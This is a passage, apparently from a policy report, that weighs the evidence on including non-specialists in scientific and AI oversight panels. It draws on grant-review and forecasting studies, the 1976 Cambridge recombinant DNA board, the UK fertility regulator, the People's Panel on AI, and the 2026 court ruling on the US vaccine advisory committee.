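Review panels are also limited by how rarely they meet and how little staff support they have. The biosecurity board is expected under its charter to meet about three times a year, but NIH lists only one meeting between May 2017 and February 2022, although its list leaves out at least the closed meeting of March 2012. The charter provides for staff support equal to a fifth of one person's time. A panel with so little help has to rely on the agency to notice problems that need the panel's attention, and it will usually hear of a fast-moving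 problem after the people in charge have decided what to do.

Advisers sometimes get their way by being stubborn. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has served on several federal committees, told Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) that one committee advised the Energy Department's leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and the leaders reluctantly agreed. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who served on NASA's astrophysics committee, recalled advice that the agency had ignored, but thought it was important to put it on record. Later critics can use that record only if the panel's meetings or reports are public, and fewer have been since 2025.

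### Closures since January 2025

The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 150 advisory committees closed at US science agencies in 2025, according to Michigan Public, while Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* gives 152. A *Nature* analysis, reprinted as Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, puts the number above 100. The counts probably differ in which agencies and dates they include. Across the whole government, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* found about 160 closures in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with a yearly average of 39 since 1997. Governments had usually created more committees than they closed.

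The health department closed 77 committees in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year. NASA lost six of its 11 committees, and NSF lost 14 of 52. The Energy Department merged six specialist committees into one. Meza, who sat on one of the six, doubts that members with only a passing knowledge of some fields can give good advice on them. Many of the remaining committees became harder for the public to follow. The health department held 91 open meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 over the previous decade, and NASA's committee meetings fell from an average of 35 to 10.

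The White House told Michigan Public that the committees it closed were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Some probably were, and Carrie Wolinetz, who ran advisory panels at NIH and opposes the scale of the cuts, accepts that some panels outlive their purpose. NASA's science chief, Nicola Fox, says the agency still gets advice from the National Academies and other sources. But Bloomberg Law found that almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the agency that used the committee. The Transportation Department, for example, wanted to keep a panel on the dangers of lithium batteries aboard aircraft. The committee on long COVID, which included patients as well as doctors, was closed before its first meeting.

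Committees that Congress had written into law were generally safer from closure. Congress created more than 580 of the government's roughly 1,000 committees, and agencies cannot close many of these on their own. NSF kept five committees for this reason, and the panels on space safety, reactors and biosecurity have the same protection. The law does less to protect a committee's membership. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, and the Department of Homeland Security has left about a dozen of its committees without members.

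In 2025 the Energy Department privately chose five researchers, all of whom had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change, to write a report on the subject. Two advocacy groups sued, and in January 2026 a court ruled that the department had violated FACA. The Act's rules on charters and balance will slow any attempt to bring back committees that have been shut down. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, told Bloomberg Law that rebuilding the system would take "lots of time and effort".

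## Do non-specialists improve a technical review?

Richard Feynman found flaws in NASA's risk estimates with little knowledge of rockets, but he was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, so his success is weak evidence of what an ordinary outsider would add to a review. Grant committees, prize contests and forecasting tournaments offer better evidence, because researchers can compare many specialists and non-specialists doing the same task. Most of the non-specialists in these studies were highly trained in another subject, so the results apply more directly to experts from other fields than to lay members.

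### What an outsider might add or miss

A non-specialist may question something that a whole field takes for granted. If AI researchers have always measured a model's danger with written exams, a police officer might be the first to ask whether a real attacker would need to pass one. Non-specialists also tend to have less at stake in the outcome. A specialist on an AI panel may own shares in a developer, hope to work for one, or have built a career on the method under review.

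Non-specialists can know more than specialists about a technology's effects outside its field, as teachers do about how a new chatbot affects homework. Specialists also have no special authority on questions without a technical answer. Tests can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but they cannot settle how much of that risk is worth accepting in return for faster medical research.

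The same lack of training can also do harm. A non-specialist may miss an error that a specialist would catch, or may defer to whichever specialist sounds most confident and so add no judgement of their own. Non-specialists are probably also easier to mislead, since someone who doesn't know which tests a developer should have run won't notice a missing one.

### Knowledge and bias in grant review

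Grant funding allows a direct comparison of two of these effects, because the scientists who know most about a proposal often have the strongest interest in its field. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the committees of working scientists that score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The working-paper version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers almost 100,000 applications and treats a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

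Better scientists attract more citations and also deserve more grants. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary reviewers. Li judged quality by counting later citations to the research each applicant had proposed. This was possible even for rejected applications, because NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research anyway.

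Each extra permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the quality of the application. Reviewers therefore favoured their own areas, but they were also better at telling good work from bad in those areas, and this slightly outweighed the bias. Li estimated that if committees had treated close applicants like strangers, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%. That is a small margin, and it may overstate the specialists' advantage, because quality was measured by citations, which come mostly from scientists in the same field as the reviewers.

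An experiment at an American medical school found that specialists were harsher on work near their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers. Some had published on the disease, some had only worked with people who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each reviewer scored a random 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

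Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. A finer measure compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers. By that measure, the most distant reviewers scored proposals about a point higher than the closest ones, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores rather than everyone's moved the average proposal about 32 places.

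Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, since the pattern was much the same across reviewers of different seniority and wasn't stronger for proposals especially close to a reviewer's own work. The experiment could not measure how good the proposals were, so it doesn't prove that the specialists were right. If they were, adding more non-specialists and averaging their scores may not help, because a flaw that none of them can see will not lower the average.

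The two studies probably found different results because NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading and meet to discuss it, while the medical school hid applicants' names. Scientists may be generous to colleagues they recognise and harsh on ideas they understand well. Reviewers of a frontier AI model will nearly always know which company built it, so an AI panel is more like the NIH committees in this respect.

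The medical school experiment also tested, in effect, whether outsiders are more open to unusual ideas. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel proposals scored badly, and distant reviewers marked them down as much as close ones did. However, the distant reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so they may have shared most of the specialists' assumptions. The experiment did not include lay people.

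If safety reviews followed the same pattern, non-specialists would tend to be lenient, because they would miss defects that a specialist would find. Leniency is a more serious fault in a safety review than in a grant competition, where it results in a wasted grant.

### Outsiders who solve problems

Outsiders do better when the task is to propose an answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems their own laboratories have failed to solve. Anyone may enter, and the average prize was about $30,000. During the study, 26 companies posted 166 problems, 993 people sent in solutions, and the companies declared 49 problems solved.

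Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants to rate how far each problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7, and received 320 usable replies, including 39 from winners. Each point further from the entrant's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect is small and statistically uncertain, and it weakened further when they excluded people who had worked in teams. Women were also more likely to win, which the paper attributes to their position outside the scientific establishment, but only seven of the winners who replied were women.

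These outsiders were hardly lay people, since 65% of them had doctorates. Nearly three-quarters of the winners built at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. They were useful because they knew a method that the company's scientists didn't. Most entries failed, but this did little harm, because the companies' own scientists judged every entry and could reject the bad ones. The equivalent in AI would be an open contest to get round a model's safeguards, in which the developer's engineers could quickly check whether each attack worked. A review panel, however, has to judge whether a model is safe, which is harder to check.

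### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for mixed groups is mathematical. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, describes a simulation of 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value. Each problem solver has an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, giving 6,840 possible solvers. A solver looks ahead by its first step length, moves there if the value is higher, then tries the next length, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a team, another solver continues from where the last one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten that had done best alone, apparently because the best ones were so alike that they got stuck in the same places.

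Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result, and it became an influential argument for diverse teams and democratic decisions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has very little content. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that for any wrong answer some solver can improve it, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. It then compares a random group, large enough to contain every type of solver, with a group of copies of the best solver. The assumptions guarantee that the mixed group always succeeds and that the copies sometimes fail.

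Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six. But if someone throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best solvers, they will almost certainly have fifty copies of the best one. Employers don't face this choice, because job applicants aren't identical copies of each other.

Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed the reason for it. Teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Because the simulation uses random values, there is no particular reason for a step length that works well from one point to work well from the next, so a high score has little to do with expertise as people normally understand it.

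Several writers have defended the simulation since then, and others have extended the criticism. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions behind the theorem and offers a version, with assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity. Whether ability or diversity wins therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the original models, concludes more moderately that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't show when.

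In one of Romaniega's examples, a less able solver is still valuable because it can take the one step that an abler solver can't. The four possible answers are worth a quarter, a half, three-quarters and one. The abler solver can get from a quarter to a half and from three-quarters to one. The other can only get from a half to three-quarters. Starting from a quarter, the abler solver alone stops at a half and the other gets nowhere, but together they reach the best answer.

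The theorem assumes that all solvers recognise a better answer when they see it. Reviewers of an AI model may not agree on what "better" means, particularly when weighing risks against benefits. One of the better reasons to include lay members is that their values differ from the specialists', and the theorem does not support that argument. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, notes that in earlier research diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability usually mattered more when the problem was technical and hard.

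### Specialists and generalists predicting AI

Skilled generalists forecast well on many subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, some of them experts in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range predictions on many topics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and both did better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

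AI was the exception. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI advances that did happen, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

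An earlier set of forecasts, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023, had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The best-calibrated predictions came from Steinhardt and from the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join. The Metaculus users therefore did at least as well as the specialists, and better than the superforecasters.

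This is probably because superforecasters rely on how often things have happened before, which is good practice in most subjects but misleads when a technology is changing much faster than in the past. The researchers followed the field, so they could revise their assumptions. A panel of capable generalists might make the superforecasters' mistake about a frontier model and conclude that a dangerous ability was still years away.

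But the generalists did not simply defer to the experts. Although the tournament encouraged participants to argue their case, at the end the median expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI test results don't settle who is right about extinction, but they weaken the case for preferring the lower figure merely because it came from superforecasters.

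The institute has since set up a standing panel, whose second round of questions drew replies from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which reports the first results, found few differences between experts and superforecasters, though experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. Both groups expected much more progress than the public did. If AI keeps progressing faster than forecast, as it did on the 2022 tournament's tests, the public's expectations will be the least accurate, which is a reason for caution about asking lay members what AI will be able to do next.

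### Adding non-specialists to a vote

Suppose two specialists on a panel must decide whether a model is safe. They learned the same methods and trust the same tests, so they always vote alike, and they are right 80% of the time. The organisers add three non-specialists, who judge independently of the specialists and of one another, and the five decide by majority vote.

The newcomers can overrule the specialists only if all three vote against them. If each newcomer is right 65% of the time, all three are right in 0.65³, or about 27%, of cases and all three are wrong in 0.35³, or about 4%. They therefore correct a mistake in 0.2 × 0.65³, or 5.5%, of cases and overturn a correct decision in 0.8 × 0.35³, or 3.4%. The panel is now right 82.1% of the time.

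| Each newcomer is right | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| 65% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 82.1% |
| 70% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 84.7% |
| 80% | 10.2% | 0.6% | 89.6% |

Newcomers who are right 55% of the time do better than chance, but they make the panel worse. The break-even point is about 61.4% accuracy, where three newcomers who agree with each other are as likely to be right as the two specialists who disagree with them. Being slightly better than chance is therefore not enough to justify giving newcomers a vote when the existing members are good.

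The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing members. The best additions are three people who are as accurate as the original specialists but make different mistakes, such as specialists from a rival school of thought or a neighbouring field. Three more specialists who always agreed with the first two would leave the panel's accuracy at 80%. An independent non-specialist who is right 65% of the time is a better addition than an excellent specialist who only repeats what the others think.

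Independence matters just as much among the newcomers. If they always vote alike, perhaps because they all rely on the same briefing from the developer, their three votes are a majority and the panel is right only 65% of the time. Someone could then manipulate the panel without persuading the specialists. If the newcomers defer to the specialists instead, the panel is still right 80% of the time, and the developer can claim that five people approved the model when only two judged it.

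Real panels are messier than this, because nobody knows how often reviewers are right about a model that has not yet caused any harm. Adding people can also make decisions worse when it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is correct. *The more the merrier?*, a 2018 study of group decisions, found that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems of this kind, which surely include judging a frontier model.

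Non-specialists may help more by asking questions than by voting on technical matters. In the example, the two specialists are wrong 20% of the time. If the newcomers' questions led the specialists to notice just over a tenth of those mistakes, the panel would do as well as it does with three extra voters who are right 65% of the time. Even someone who is right only 55% of the time might ask such a question, since people often sense that an explanation is flawed before they can give the right one.

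Questions can also do harm, because a persistent but mistaken questioner could talk the specialists out of a correct answer. The specialists are right four times as often as they are wrong, so questions improve the review only if they correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they spoil right ones. This seems achievable, since a specialist who understands the subject can usually explain why a worry is misplaced. But it depends on the specialists having to answer, and on the newcomers being willing to ask again if the answer is vague.

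This arithmetic does not apply to choices about values. The specialists' 80% has no meaning when the question is how much danger to accept for a given benefit, so lay members have a much better claim to a vote on that question. Specialists could estimate the risk, and the whole panel could then decide whether to accept it.

### Public auditors and company boards

Recent work on AI auditing fits this division of labour quite well. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents audited two AI tools. One tool predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the coming year. The other, a prototype, analyses speech to help psychologists understand children's bonds with their carers.

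The volunteers had no AI expertise, but they easily found possible problems with both tools, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. They were much less confident about how to measure the harm, though step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. They also disliked marking each aspect of a tool as a pass or a fail, and asked for a third option.

With only 17 people, the study can't establish how often such an audit would catch a harm that professionals would miss. The tools also had a narrow purpose that a patient or parent could readily understand. A parent can more easily imagine how a system might misread a shy child than how a general-purpose model might help someone attack a water supply. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues for involving people with direct experience of an AI system's effects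 at every stage, from designing an evaluation to collecting the data and interpreting the results. The article doesn't test this experimentally, but the Glasgow workshops support at least the case for involving them in the design, since people who help to design a test can point out harms that it would otherwise leave out.

Most company directors are non-specialists, so boards have to decide whether to add a specialist. In *Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026), Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, give reasons against appointing a designated AI expert, though they would not discourage a company that had found a suitable candidate. They argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to be a director of a public company, and that those who do may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or commercial ties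 to suppliers. The other directors might also defer to the expert, challenge managers less and stop learning about AI themselves.

Gesser and colleagues would prefer every director to have a basic understanding of AI and the board to consult outside advisers. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, protects directors from lawsuits when they rely in good faith on the company's managers or on experts the company chose with reasonable care, but it doesn't ensure that the advice is right. A board that learns about AI mainly from the company's chief technology officer depends on one of the people it is supposed to oversee, and may not know enough to notice what the officer has left out.

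The lawyers are right to worry about deference. If ten directors always follow the one expert, the board is only as accurate as that expert. But the same would be true if they followed the chief technology officer, who has more reason to reassure them. The lawyers also say that only a very small percentage of companies have AI so fundamental to their business that they need an expert director. The developers of frontier models clearly belong to that group, and they would do better to appoint at least two specialists with different backgrounds, so that the other directors could hear them disagree.

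## What have lay members done on bodies that oversee science?

Most of the outsiders in the experiments on accuracy had doctorates or excellent forecasting records, so evidence about ordinary members of the public comes mainly from bodies that have given them a formal role in overseeing science. One of the first was a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which advised the city in 1976 on whether Harvard and MIT could safely do a new kind of genetic research.

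### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Biologists themselves warned about the dangers of recombinant DNA research, or gene-splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. In 1974 many of them supported a voluntary pause on some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that ranked laboratories by how well they contained organisms, from P1, the least secure, to P4.

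That same month a local newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with Harvard, called public hearings. He told the university's scientists, in a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

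Sullivan chose residents from different walks of life after rejecting two other kinds of board, as he explained in a letter in the City of Cambridge's records (1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without preconceived views.

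Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the members of a board that combined lay people with experts from other fields. The lay members included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, and a woman active in a neighbourhood committee. The experts included a doctor certified in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. The board was not entirely neutral. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that one member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group that had campaigned about the risks of DNA research. The chairman, who was also the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members, four men and four women.

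Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians and activists. The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and for reports from their own safety committees, and it could hire consultants if Sullivan agreed. It worked like a jury, and Scheffler reports that it wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

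In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under conditions stricter than NIH's. The most important would require P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Universities would also have to test whether their organisms resisted common antibiotics, try to detect the organisms in laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses.

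The board's new chairman, Daniel Hayes, said that members had taken most of these conditions from other groups' reports, and that the rule about the weakened strain came from a University of Michigan study, according to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*. The members themselves decided which precautions were worth the trouble. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the conditions strict enough for P4 experiments.

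The council passed the conditions into law by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977, seven weeks after the board reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) allowed fines of $200 a day for laboratories that broke the rules and let the health commissioner close them. It banned experiments that needed stronger containment and set up a permanent city biohazards committee. It also called for each university's safety committee to include at least one community representative with no ties to the institution. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted for the board's rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

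The extra precautions may not have made anyone safer. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else, according to Cambridge Day (2026). David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city barred research he wanted to do and NIH allowed. The board probably achieved more by making the research politically acceptable. The mayor had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which no scientist could give, and the board persuaded the council to accept less.

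The board was weakest on questions that the city had not asked. It had to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and it said that the deeper philosophical issues were outside its remit. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks that almost all of the debate was about accidental releases and that people ignored the possibility of bioterrorism. In *Dealing With Experts*, published in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) wanted the board to ask who would gain from genetic engineering and who would bear the risks. Similarly, if a board were asked whether an AI model might leak from a company's servers, it could give a careful answer and never consider what the company's customers might do with the model.

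### What happened after the board reported

Cambridge nearly lost its new system within three years. Members left the biohazards committee, and by spring 1979 its chairman said that there would soon be no properly constituted committee to enforce the rules. The city had also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked in 1980 about opening a laboratory.

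Biogen helped to restore the law rather than take advantage of the gap. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and had found that officials in nearby towns without such rules were also worried about genetic research. An executive wrote that Cambridge was preferable because "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual review of its permit, which could have shut down an expensive plant at any time. The council agreed to annual inspections instead and passed a revised ordinance in 1981.

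The original board had met again in December 1980, before the council voted, to question Biogen's president. Many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which often leaked into basements. Nobody could yet say whether the laboratory would be connected to them. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. The members did not need to understand genetics to ask where the waste would go, and the question proved relevant in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

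Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the town began to consider a ban, and the company gave up. It opened in Boston instead, met more opposition there, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. About 90 communities in the Boston area had passed rules of their own by 2024, according to Scheffler, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. The universities would have attracted many of these companies anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

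By then the city had reasons to welcome biotechnology companies. Sullivan told the revived biohazards committee that its job was "not to obstruct" biotechnology. Vellucci privately assured the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes, but said he would "roast" him at the public hearing. Residents with no stake in a laboratory can gain a financial interest in it once it pays local taxes. The same could happen to members of a lay panel in a town that depends on an AI company's data centre.

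### Public members at the National Institutes of Health

NIH had its own committee for this research, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which wrote the 1976 guidelines. Scientists dominated it at first. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, proposed giving a third of the seats to public members, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). In late 1978 the committee added several non-scientists on the orders of the health secretary, Joseph Califano. Its next chairman, Ray Thornton, was a former congressman. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar meeting, was among the scientists who protested, fearing that laymen would not understand the issues.

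The enlarged committee relaxed the guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s, although Berg's view implied that it would be slow to accept evidence that the research was safe. Some of the Asilomar organisers then wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary, but Thornton and Fredrickson kept it and loosened the rules further. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, gives this account in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson. The public members did not block the changes, but the evidence probably mattered more than who sat on the committee, since other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time.

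Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. He credits the system's success partly to the committee's open meetings and published records, Fredrickson's regular briefings, and the independence Fredrickson allowed it. Researchers also risked losing their NIH grants if they broke the guidelines. When Martin Cline, a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without authorisation, he lost some of his NIH funding. Companies without NIH grants were free to ignore the committee, though some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted their plans voluntarily.

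The committee later reviewed proposals to put altered genes into patients. Walters chaired the working group that wrote the guidelines for these reviews. They took place in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the same experiments in private. By 2014 the Institute of Medicine thought the research was no longer controversial enough to justify the extra review, and advised keeping individual reviews for exceptional cases, such as those using new technologies. NIH replaced the committee in December 2019. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, complained that, with limited exceptions, the United States no longer had a national body to review proposed genetic engineering experiments.

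Local biosafety committees at universities, companies and hospitals now do most of the work. They still include community members as well as scientists, but the public can no longer see most of the process. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) suggests that most Americans have never heard of these committees.

### A British regulator with a non-specialist majority

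Unlike the American public members, who gave advice, non-specialists in Britain have been given binding power. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, and anyone who creates or uses an embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: doctors, people who have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, and people who have helped to fund or commission such work. These specialists must make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. Non-specialists must therefore be in the majority, though they need not be lay people in the strict sense, because lawyers and philosophy professors also count as non-specialists.

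The authority's handling of mitochondrial donation shows how a lay majority can work. The technique uses a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases, and the child has a small amount of the donor's DNA. Parliament legalised it in 2015. A panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence and recommended cautious use in some cases, and in December 2016 the authority decided to let clinics apply for permission. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle the following year.

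The scientists estimated the risk, and the authority, on which scientists were a minority, decided whether to accept it. Because the authority followed the scientists' advice, the case does not show that its non-specialist members changed the result, but it does show that a majority of non-specialists can regulate a difficult technology without rejecting it just for being unfamiliar. An AI regulator could adopt almost the same rule, barring anyone who has worked for or funded developers from the chair and reserving a third of the other seats for specialists.

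### One seat among many on research ethics committees

Non-scientists most often have a formal role on research ethics committees, which approve or reject studies on human subjects. American rules require each committee to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. In most cases the committee cannot approve a study at a meeting unless such a member is present, so even one non-scientist has some power.

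Elsewhere, lay members may be few or absent. Ten of the 12 committees surveyed in *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* had lay or non-scientist members. One committee required a third of its members to be lay people, including a traditional chief, and another asked the local community to nominate someone. In *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt*, a survey of 12 committees, physicians held about 70% of the seats and only half of the committees had a community member. People from outside medicine, science and law made up 13.7% of the members, or one to two people on an average committee of ten.

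One or two lay members can ask why a consent form is so hard to read, but they can't outvote eight or nine professionals, and they need some confidence to keep disagreeing with them. The British authority avoids this problem because most of its members are non-specialists, and the Cambridge board avoided it because it had no biologists to defer to.

### The People's Panel on AI

Lay panels on AI have so far had much less time and power. The People's Panel on AI met for a week in the autumn of 2023 during the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the British government's summit on AI safety. Its 12 members were selected at random from across the United Kingdom, according to the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, which helped to run it. They attended the main sessions, tried out generative AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel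 on AI Bulletin 3*).

Four months later, three members joined the organisers to discuss what the panel had achieved. Connected by Data (2024), the campaign group that convened it, reported that the panel was "still having a ripple effect on discussions about policy making". This is the organisers' own judgement, and influencing discussions falls well short of changing the law. The panel has had at least one clearer use. Its members contributed to a review of evidence on AI that a researcher presented in Parliament, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*.

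The Cambridge board had several advantages over this panel, though its members did not start with a better grasp of science. It had months instead of a week, so members could hear a claim, think about it and question the next witness about it. It also had a specific decision to advise on, which the council had to make before the moratorium ran out. A panel on AI in general has no such decision to advise on, but a lay panel could be asked whether a company should release a particular model, or how much evidence of safety the company should have to produce first.

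The Cambridge members could also call witnesses who disagreed with one another. Park and Thacher thought a major reason the board could resist Harvard, MIT and NIH was that scientists who opposed the research, and technicians who worked in the laboratories, were willing to testify. Lay members can rarely find a technical flaw by themselves, but they can notice when one expert has failed to answer another. Many of the people who know an AI model best work for its developer, so a lay panel would need the power to hear from employees who disagree with the company, and those employees would need some protection.

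Random selection is probably an improvement on what Cambridge did. Sullivan chose the board himself, and a city manager who wanted a particular answer could have picked members who would give it, so Park and Thacher warned that other cities could not count on the same method. But they doubted that random selection would be enough, since people chosen at random may still defer to experts unless some of them have experience of challenging authority. The Cambridge board had a former mayor, a former city councillor and an academic who studied public policy, all used to arguing with officials. A randomly chosen panel would probably need independent staff to help its members do the same.

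## When does a lack of expertise make an advisory body unfit?

The Cambridge board had no biologists, yet scientists on both sides of the dispute were impressed by its work. But in March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended 13 of the 15 members of the committee that advises the US government on vaccines, largely because too few of them knew enough about vaccines. Nearly all the members he judged to lack this expertise were doctors or scientists from other fields.

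Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines and when. It is separate from the childhood vaccine commission that reserves seats for the parents of injured children. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members. He named the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

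### Advice with legal consequences

ACIP makes recommendations, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt them. But Murphy (2026) explains in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Congress has attached legal duties to those recommendations. Once the director adopts a recommendation, most private health plans must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the health service for military veterans also tie benefits to the committee's work.

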